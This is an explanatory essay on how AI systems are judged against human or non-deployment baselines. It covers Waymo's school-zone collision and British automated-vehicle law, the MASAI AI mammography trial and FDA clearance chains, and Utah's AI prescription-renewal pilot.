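If the comparison starts too early, almost any collision looks avoidable. Koopman suggests that a careful driver might have taken a different route altogether, but by that reasoning even a driver who crawled past the school could be at fault for being there. A fairer starting point is the moment when a careful driver could have recognised the risk without knowing what would happen next. In Santa Monica, that moment came before the girl appeared, because the car had just stopped outside the school and, at that hour, children were likely to be getting out of the queued vehicles. Driving at 13 mph instead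 of 17 would have added only about one second to passing 100 feet of traffic.

It's still unclear how fast a careful human would have driven. Researchers could measure the speeds of drivers passing the same queue on school mornings, but they would have to decide whether to use the average driver or the more cautious ones. Waymo's comparison would still hold if it started earlier and nearly all attentive drivers passed at 17 mph or more, but not if the careful ones slowed to 12 or 13.

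Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON doesn't cover how a driver handles blocked views or slows down in advance, and write that a separate model could test those skills. In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo (2026) describes it as a model of a "careful and competent" driver, the phrase used in British law, and says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids it before an emergency develops.

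*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. Its simulated driver repeatedly predicts what other vehicles might do and compares its current plan with those predictions. When enough evidence builds up that the plan is becoming unsuitable, the driver chooses a new one. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a vehicle ahead braking and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, a vehicle pulling out at an intersection.

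None of the three situations involved a pedestrian. The model also assumes that other road users will follow the rules until there is evidence that they won't. People need some such assumption to drive at all, but near a school it largely determines the model's result, because a driver who expects children to stay out of the road has no reason to slow down beside the queue. For ReD to be a useful baseline for Santa Monica, Waymo would have to justify what the model assumes about children with evidence of how children and drivers behave near schools.

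### What the investigations have found

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children around. The comparison with an attentive driver therefore includes how the car approached. The agency also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, whether they obey the speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. It has not announced a finding. Its later inquiry into Waymo's cars and school buses is separate.

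The NTSB's 3 March account established the sequence of events, the 17 mph speed and the position of the speed-limit boundary. The agency didn't report the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone or whether the software had responded to the school or the queue, and it didn't assess Waymo's claim about an attentive human. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* adds a preliminary police finding that the girl crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. This may matter for legal fault, but children often cross in the wrong place, and a careful driver near a school has to allow for that.

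NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

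## British law on self-driving vehicles: two baselines in one statute

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the British government authorise self-driving vehicles, but the transport secretary must first write a statement of safety principles. Section 2 sets two aims for those principles. The first uses a human-performance baseline, under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The second uses a non-deployment baseline, under which road safety in Great Britain should be better with the vehicles than without them.

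Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car qualifies if it can drive itself "to an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. An individual car doesn't have to meet either aim. The minister must have particular regard to the principles when judging whether a car qualifies, and the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) say this duty continues for as long as a vehicle is authorised. The minister can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told MPs that the government planned to put the statement before them in 2027.

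### A fleet that meets one aim and misses the other

Suppose the average driver injures 3 people per million miles, a careful and competent driver 1.5, and a robotaxi 1. A fleet of these robotaxis that drives 10 million miles a year injures 10 people, so it easily meets the first aim.

Whether the fleet makes the roads safer depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. If they would all have gone by car with average drivers, those drivers would have injured 30 people. The fleet injures 10, so it prevents 20 injuries. But suppose only 3 million of the fleet's miles replace car journeys, and the other passengers would have caught buses that run anyway. The replaced car journeys would have injured 9 people, so the roads are slightly more dangerous with the fleet.

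A less safe fleet can have the opposite result. Robotaxis that injured 2 people per million miles would not be as safe as a careful and competent driver, but they would still prevent 10 injuries a year if every mile they drove replaced a mile driven by an average driver.

| Robotaxi injuries per million miles | Share of fleet miles that replace car driving | Injuries caused | Injuries avoided | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver? | Roads safer than otherwise? |
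|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 30% | 10 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 100% | 20 | 30 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | 20 | 15 | No | No |

In general:

change in injuries = fleet miles × (robotaxi rate − share replacing car driving × average driver's rate)

The roads become safer only if the share exceeds the robotaxi rate divided by the average driver's rate. For the better fleet, that ratio is one third.

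That threshold rises as human driving improves. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022–2024. If other measures reduced the average driver's rate by that much, from 3 to 1.05, about 95% of the better fleet's miles would have to replace car driving. The fleet could therefore meet the second aim at launch but miss it ten years later, even if its own driving got no worse.

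Officials testing a car before approval can't know who will ride in it, so they can only check the second aim properly after deployment. The Act requires the government to report every year on how the authorised fleet performs. But one extra injury a year, as in the example, would be too small a change to notice in the national statistics.

London can also raise the question through Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's transport and must consent before the government grants permits for driverless passenger services there. In October 2026, after the consultation on the principles had closed, the London Assembly Transport Committee urged TfL in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) to consider factors beyond the cars' driving, such as congestion and its effect on buses. The committee was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would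 apply to London's complex roads.

### How Parliament ended up with both aims

The Act grew out of a four-year review by two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. They consulted on three possible standards for a self-driving vehicle:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
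- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded thought the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The commissions left the choice to ministers because it depends on which risks the public will accept. Their report, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill* debate (2024), calls this "essentially a political question".

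In 2022 the government of the day proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* consultation (2026), 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions. The House of Commons Transport Committee also wanted more ambition, and in September 2023 it called the proposal "too weak and too vague", as an MP recalled in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate*.

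The Bill that went to the House of Lords contained only the second aim, that roads should be safer than they would otherwise be. Lord Tunnicliffe, a Labour peer, objected that this amounted to the third option, beating the average driver. The minister, Lord Davies of Gower, replied that Lord Tunnicliffe had misunderstood. The two standards coincide if every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by an average driver, but not if some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

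Tunnicliffe's own amendment, in UK Parliament's list for the committee stage, would have compared road safety with the level expected if careful and competent people drove the same vehicles. This would have removed the non-deployment baseline. In the invented example, the better robotaxi fleet injures 10 people, while careful human drivers would injure 15 over the same 10 million miles, so the fleet would pass however many of its passengers had switched from buses.

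The government instead kept the original aim and added the standard of a careful and competent driver, in an amendment dated 30 January 2024 (UK Parliament's list for the report stage). Tunnicliffe supported this. In Parallel Parliament's record of the February debate, he described the new standard as today's driving without the "distracted, the drowsy, the drunk, the drugged and the disqualified". He had earlier proposed a "toddler test", based on what someone will have to tell the mother when a self-driving car first kills a small child. He thought it would be defensible to tell her that a careful and competent driver would also have hit the child, because then automation was not the cause.

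That defence requires someone to establish what such a driver would have done, which was the difficulty in Santa Monica. The defence also leaves out the second aim. If a robotaxi that had replaced a bus journey killed a child, the child's mother could answer that no car would have been there without the robotaxi.

### What "careful and competent" means

British law already uses the phrase. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. Someone whose driving falls below it can be guilty of careless driving. The law therefore treats it as a minimum for every driver at all times. This minimum is still higher than the average, because the average includes the times when people fail to meet it.

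Courts can apply the standard to one driver on one occasion without defining it in advance, but a regulator that approves thousands of identical cars before they carry passengers needs something more specific. In summer 2025 the government asked for suggestions. The 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, produced no clear definition. The Department for Transport's summary (2026) reports that some respondents objected to any human benchmark. They feared that comparison with people, especially average ones, would lock in an unambitious standard, and pointed out that the public expects much more of railways and airlines.

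Most respondents described good driving by listing things a good driver does. The draft principles, published on 17 June 2026, take the same approach. A vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control
3. predict and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly the most vulnerable
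8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the place where it operates

The third principle covers what a car does both before and during an emergency. An investigator applying it could ask whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica should have slowed down before the girl appeared.

The sixth is meant to protect groups who could face more risk even as total casualties fall. Cyclists, pedestrians and others had told the Law Commissions that no existing group should face greater risk than it does now, even if the vehicles saved lives overall. The draft is weaker, saying only that designers should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. It might allow a small increase for cyclists if everyone else gained a lot, and it doesn't define how large an increase would be disproportionate.

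### Why the government chose behaviours over statistics

Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as the safest few per cent of them. The government gave several reasons for refusing:

- British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time.
- Risk varies by type of road, and local figures are hard to obtain. Some police forces have also had problems recording collisions.
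- Crash figures arrive too late, because the minister has to decide before the cars have driven enough to produce any.

The last reason is the strongest. A record like Waymo's takes tens of millions of driverless miles, which a company can't collect in Britain without permission to operate there. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, also argued that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics would be largely ineffective until self-driving vehicles were as widespread as human-driven ones. By then, it would be too late to use the statistics to decide whether to allow the vehicles.

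The case for behaviours depends on the department's assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. A driving test gives reasonable evidence that a person will drive carefully and competently, because a learner who handles a pedestrian crossing well probably also understands that children run into the road. Software can pass the same test and still have a fault that no human learner would have. Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles before an update made them pass stopped school buses.

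The step from safer driving to safer roads is also uncertain, because tests of a car's behaviour cannot show whether its passengers used to take the bus. The annual reports will have to check both steps using the kind of outcome data that the government considered impractical at the approval stage. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (10 September 2026), from the transport-technology association ITS UK, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics.

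The draft still allows statistical comparisons, but under its tenth principle any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This would rule out comparing a robotaxi in London with the average driver in Phoenix. It would also deal with the objection that the average includes drunk drivers, but a crash rate for sober drivers is hard to produce, as Waymo pointed out in America.

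### The UN rules and the Dutch driving examiner

Britain's standard closely matches an international one. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. The draft quoted in the British consultation requires an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must also show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits, and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road.

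Countries use these rules for type approval, the technical check that a vehicle model must pass before sale. A type-approval authority examines a vehicle and its maker, so it is well placed to apply a human-performance baseline, but it can't know how many people in a given city will switch from the bus to a self-driving vehicle.

The British government cited the UN wording to argue against a higher standard. It said anything stricter would add to the international requirements for developers, slow approvals and delay the safety benefits. It also argued that nobody had defined a standard above "careful and competent". Respondents who described one mostly listed the same behaviours.

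In its work on automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver more precisely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors then compare the system's driving with that level in several categories. This standard is much more demanding than an ordinary driving test, and assessors can observe how real people who meet it drive.

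The Dutch example weakens the claim that a higher standard cannot be defined. Britain could keep the UN wording and choose a reference driver as skilled as the Dutch one, or it could refer to its own advanced driving test, as a participant in government research suggested. Both countries would then use the phrase "careful and competent", but the baseline would depend on which driver each regulator chose. British officials have taken a step in this direction by adapting the assessment framework that driving examiners use. They intend to apply it first to commercial pilot schemes, before full authorisation begins.

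### The cost of waiting for safer cars

The government's other objection to a higher standard is that people may die while developers try to meet it. The best-known estimate of these deaths comes from the American research organisation RAND. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled US road deaths under a policy that allowed self-driving cars onto the market once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and under one that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

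Kalra and Groves compared the policies under many combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all cases in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some cases the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose human drivers kill 1,500 people a year, and self-driving cars would drive a tenth of all miles as soon as the law allowed them. Cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would save 15 lives a year (1,500 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the cars become 75% safer than human drivers after five years under either policy, waiting until then would result in 75 more deaths with no offsetting benefit.

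The result changes if an early launch damages later adoption. Once the cars are 75% safer, they save about 112 lives a year. If a shocking early crash made regulators ban them for just one of those later years, the ban would cause more deaths than the five-year wait would have. A single crash led Cruise to withdraw its driverless service, though Waymo carried on.

A regulator would also struggle to know that a car was 10% safer. Human drivers in the four urban areas of the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet no safer than those drivers would be in about 264 fatal crashes over 12 billion miles. A fleet 10% safer would be in about 26 fewer, but a fleet that was no safer would have a shortfall that large by chance about one time in twenty. So even 12 billion miles, about 44 times Waymo's driverless total, would give only moderately strong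 evidence, and a fleet driving where fatal crashes are rarer would need more miles. A regulator could detect the improvement sooner from injury data, if deaths fell in proportion to injuries. A regulator who tried to approve cars once they were 10% safer could easily approve some that were more dangerous than human drivers.

The model also uses the average driver as its baseline, and its self-driving miles replace miles driven by humans. It doesn't cover passengers who would otherwise have taken the bus.

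If delay is a good reason to reject a standard above the careful and competent driver, it's also a reason to consider a lower one. The hypothetical fleet that injured 2 people per million miles would prevent 10 injuries a year by replacing average drivers, but it would not meet the government's minimum. Davies warned the Lords that a stringent early target could hold back near-term safety improvements, but neither he nor the 2026 consultation estimated how many deaths any standard would prevent or cause.

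How much delay a higher standard would cause depends on how safe the cars already are. If they are far safer than the average driver, as Waymo's record suggests, some could probably meet a stricter standard now, and most of the delay would come from the extra paperwork. A company whose cars were barely as safe as a careful driver would have to wait longer.

### How safe the public wants the cars to be

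The government commissioned workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of automated vehicles. Afterwards 73% did, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026).

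The increase is large, but it came after the organisers had shown people a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average. Participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood it this way, and most rejected the average driver as too low a standard. They disagreed about how high the benchmark was. One person thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others associated the phrase with the best 5%. Most drivers believed the majority of British drivers already met the benchmark, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester believed this.

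The researchers recommended telling the public that the "careful and competent" benchmark matches "only the standard of the very best drivers". Its ordinary legal meaning is much less demanding, the minimum that every driver owes to others. If the government wins support with the first description but approves cars by the second, people will get cars that are less safe than the ones they agreed to. When the workshops discussed examples of road incidents, participants rarely accepted any excuse and assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash.

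Experiments elsewhere have found that people demand even more safety. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. The answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. This is a 75% to 80% reduction in risk, about the same as under the stricter policies in the RAND model. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be roughly one hundredth of current traffic risk.

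Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found two reasons for such demands in studies with more than 4,500 participants. People trust algorithms less than humans, and most think they drive better than average. Someone who believes this has no reason to switch to a car that only beats the average driver. Most of them can't be much better than other drivers, so if regulators adopted the standard people asked for, some would keep driving themselves when the software would have been safer.

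People also misjudge the human safety record they want self-driving cars to beat. In a British survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023, and the average guess was less than half the true figure (DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*). If someone who makes the average guess wants cars to be five times as safe as human drivers, the level of harm they have in mind is less than a tenth of the actual level. Correcting the figure may not change many minds, because accident statistics mostly reinforced what people in the workshops already believed.

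Not all opposition comes from doubts about whether the cars will be safe enough. A poll for the London Assembly found that 42% of Londoners opposed driverless taxis, and YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars, even though they tend to expect the cars to eventually become as safe as human-driven ones. People in the workshops cared a great deal about who had checked the cars. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

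## AI in breast screening: no worse than two radiologists

Robotaxi researchers had to match roads, years and cities because trips had not been randomly assigned to software or people. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in southern Sweden used random assignment. Two radiologists read half of the women's mammograms in the usual way, while software determined whether a second radiologist would read each of the others. The researchers used existing practice as the baseline and aimed to show that the new procedure was not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance.

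### How the trial worked

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. This double reading catches more cancers than a single reading, but it takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used a program called Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, to give each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision, so MASAI tested radiologists using software,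 not software alone.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites. The human baseline was strong, because 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable measure of benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill, and treating those only harms her.

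### The results and the non-inferiority test

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
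|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A non-inferiority trial turns such figures into a verdict as follows:

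1. Before the trial, the researchers decide how much worse the new method may be. In MASAI, the AI group's interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher, a ratio of 1.20.
2. Afterwards, they divide one rate by the other. Here 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers with AI.
3. They calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. It ran from 0.65 to 1.18.
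4. They compare the top of that range with the margin. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI procedure passed.

To show that AI was better, the researchers would have needed the whole range to lie below 1. "No worse" is shorthand, since the data are still compatible with 18% more interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that it was not statistically significant.

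The trial only just passed. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the top of the range would have been about 1.21 and the trial would have failed, even with nine fewer cases than double reading. The range is wide because interval cancers are rare. If both groups had had exactly the same rate, the trial would have needed about 260,000 women to pass. In a trial of this size, the AI group had to do about 11% better than double reading to meet the 20% margin.

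The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it can be misleading because radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, which raises sensitivity even if no interval cancer is avoided. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the actual improvement.

Random assignment should also have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never. Hernström and colleagues found that they were mainly small invasive cancers, with no increase in the least aggressive type of early, non-invasive cancer. That counts against the worry that AI mostly finds harmless tumours. Later screening rounds will give better evidence,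 because they should find fewer dangerous cancers in the AI group if AI is catching them early.

### Who should set the margin

With double reading, there were 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the 20% margin allowed about 35 more. In return, the AI procedure saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this is about 1,840 hours, close to a year of one radiologist's work.

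The margin limits reading errors less strictly than it appears to. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. In MASAI's comparison group, that would be 35 to 53 cancers per 100,000 women. If all 35 extra cases allowed by the margin came from overlooking such signs, these errors would rise by at least two-thirds and could double.

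The researchers chose the margin themselves. *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's entry in a public registry, defined success three days before the first woman enrolled, so nobody could adjust the margin to fit the results. It cites the "interplay" between interval cancers and workload as the reason for the margin. Lång and colleagues repeat this reason in their paper but give no calculation to show why the margin should be 20% rather than 10% or 30%.

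A small margin is also impractical. With a 10% margin, MASAI would have failed, and a trial would have needed nearly a million women to pass even if both methods performed equally well. But the number of women researchers can recruit has nothing to do with how many extra cancers those women would accept.

Radiologists and their employers gain directly from a lighter workload, while the women screened bear the risk of a late diagnosis. This is a good reason for someone other than the investigators to set the margin, or at least approve it, after asking women what they would accept. Women also have an interest in reducing the workload, because where a clinic can't find enough radiologists, the alternative to AI may be a long wait rather than a second reader. In that case, a non-deployment baseline would justify a wider margin.

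Whoever sets a margin should also state it as a number of cases, because percentages can mislead. A British trial, *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance in people*, used a margin of 3 percentage points of survival among women already treated for breast cancer, or up to 30 more deaths from the disease per 1,000 women. A 3% margin sounds far stricter than MASAI's 20%, but the two trials concern different groups and different harms, so these figures don't show which margin was more lenient.

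MASAI also had an absolute limit. After the first 80,000 women, the researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 or lower. The ordinary programme found about 5 per 1,000, so a procedure that found a third fewer cancers would still have been above the limit. The AI group's actual rate was 6.1, so the low limit made no difference to the trial, but the researchers' first claim that the procedure was "safe" partly meant that its detection rate was above that limit.

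In MASAI's interim results, 30,464 women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. Leaving those mammograms to software would remove about two-thirds of the remaining readings but would miss perhaps six of the 244 cancers found. MASAI took place in Skåne, where the regional council on methods and priorities later recommended limiting the use of AI as the only first reader to research (Region Skåne, *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi*, 2024).

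### Consent in Sweden and Norway

Women learned about MASAI from their screening invitations and text-message reminders, which linked to a website with the details. Anyone who didn't want to take part had to say so at the appointment, and only 172 of 106,106 did. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent. Neither Lång and colleagues nor Hernström and colleagues report why, so it's unclear whether the authority based the waiver on low risk, as an American review board would have had to.

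The small number of refusals is weak evidence that women agreed to take part, because a woman who never opened the link also counted as a participant. The opt-out system did keep the trial close to ordinary screening, which Lång and colleagues list as a strength. If only the most motivated women had signed up, the results might not have applied to everyone else.

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two similar trials that compare AI plus one or two radiologists with the usual two. In these trials, by contrast, women must sign a consent form before the researchers assign them to a group.

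### A different baseline in the United States

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes an American institution that began using Transpara in 2024. The radiologist reading each mammogram could follow or ignore the software's advice, and decided whether to call the woman back.

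An American clinic has no second reader to remove, so it can't get MASAI's main reduction in readings. If it copied the Swedish procedure exactly, it would have to add a second reader for the roughly 7% of mammograms with the highest score.

Whether a new method is an improvement can also depend on the country. Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading found 5.0 per 1,000 in MASAI, so single reading might have found about 4.6. A method that found 4.8 would be worse than current screening for Swedish women but better for American women.

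ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* estimates that more than 99.8% of the women whom the software rated low-risk had no cancer, and suggests that American radiologists could review such mammograms more quickly. But fewer than 1% of women in the MASAI trial had cancer at all, so a rule that declared every woman healthy would have been right about 99.2% of the time. The software does better than that rule, but by less than one percentage point. The trial also didn't measure how long radiologists spent on each mammogram, so it can't show that faster reading is safe.

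### How Transpara won US clearance

To sell Transpara in the United States, ScreenPoint needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers of moderate-risk devices can usually get it by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The summary in FDA (2024), the clearance of Transpara 2.1.0, gives the usual argument that the new device has the same intended use as its predicate, that their technical differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and that tests show the new device performs at least as well.

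The predicate for the first Transpara, in 2018, was a program called OsteoDetect. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, OsteoDetect highlights wrist fractures on X-rays. ScreenPoint argued that both products help clinicians find abnormalities in images without replacing their judgement, and the FDA agreed.

The FDA relied on more than the resemblance. Software of this type must also meet "special controls", one of which requires evidence that clinicians perform better with the software than without it. In the study ScreenPoint used, according to the summary on Innolitics, fourteen American radiologists read the same 240 mammograms twice, once with Transpara and once without, at least a month apart.

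The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. The average rose from 0.866 to 0.886, so the radiologists ranked about 89 of every 100 such pairs correctly instead of 87. Twelve of the 14 radiologists improved.

The first American clearance involved a human-performance baseline and required an improvement on it, whereas MASAI required only non-inferiority. But the test was done in a laboratory. Of the 240 mammograms, 100 showed cancer, a far higher share than in real screening, and nobody followed the women to count interval cancers.

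ScreenPoint then used its own earlier versions for comparison:

| Version | Cleared | Software it was tested against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Transpara | November 2018 | None (predicate: OsteoDetect) | 14 radiologists with and without it |
| 1.6.0 | March 2020 | Transpara 1.3.0 | 18 radiologists with and without it, plus software tests |
| 1.7.0 (used in MASAI) | June 2021 | Transpara 1.6.0 | Software tests on 9,122 past exams |
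| 1.7.2 | August 2022 | Its predecessor | Software tests on 10,690 past exams |
| 2.1.0 | November 2024 | Transpara 1.7.2 | Software tests on 10,207 past exams |

Innolitics reports that in the study for version 1.6.0, which covered three-dimensional mammograms, the average AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863. It also reports that ScreenPoint relied on an earlier clinical study for version 1.5.0 instead of doing a new one. The summaries for versions 1.7.0 and 2.1.0 include no new study of radiologists either.

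### Whether chains of equivalence drift

Critics object that this system allows the same drift as comparing each AI model with the last, because a device slightly worse than its predecessor may still count as equivalent.

MASAI's margin shows how far this could go. Suppose a screening programme changed its method four times, and each change raised the interval cancer rate by the full 20%:

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07

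The rate would have doubled, although no single step exceeded the margin. This extreme is unlikely, because a method that was truly 20% worse would pass a well-run trial only about one time in 40. Methods that were worse by a smaller amount would pass more often.

In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee made the more basic criticism that the FDA had never assessed the safety and effectiveness of many of the devices at the start of these chains, so equivalence to them proved little. The committee wanted a new system, but the FDA defended the existing one. In 2018 the FDA said it would encourage manufacturers to use more recent predicates. Newer predicates help when an old device sets a low standard, but small losses can still accumulate from one recent device to the next.

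Transpara's accuracy shows no sign of such a decline. In the tests of version 1.7.0 on ordinary mammograms, which Innolitics reproduces, the software's own AUC rose from 0.929 to 0.949. Innolitics says version 1.7.2 was at least non-inferior to its predecessor, and ScreenPoint reported that 2.1.0 was superior to 1.7.2.

The baseline has changed. The first clearance compared radiologists using Transpara with the same radiologists working alone, whereas the recent ones compare software with software. Better software will usually help the person using it, but radiologists who come to trust it may check its results less carefully. Lång and colleagues warn that this over-reliance could grow over time, and a test of the software alone can't detect it.

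The FDA also requires manufacturers to report harm after a device goes on sale. This works better for a device that breaks than for one that misses a tumour, because a missed cancer may take years to appear, and people may not connect it with the software even then.

MASAI provides much better evidence about people using version 1.7.0, but only for the Swedish procedure. The trial took nearly five years, and the FDA had cleared newer versions before the final results came out in January 2026. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. Testing every version on the same mammograms would reveal a gradual decline that could be missed by comparing each version only with the one before it, but it wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the software.

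## Utah's AI prescription renewals: compared with a doctor, or with no renewal?

A radiologist made every final decision in the MASAI trial, but Utah is testing software that may eventually make some medical decisions alone. In January 2026 the state began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving each renewal and later without one. In its proposal, Doctronic called a routine refill a "lower risk patient encounter" that could receive less regulatory scrutiny. Whether the risk is low depends on what would otherwise have happened. A careful doctor might have checked the patient's records, a hurried one might have approved the request in seconds, or the patient might have run out of medicine.

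### How the pilot works

In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement to stop enforcing some of its licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

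The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The list of drugs it may renew has 192 entries, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

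A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
4. It either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

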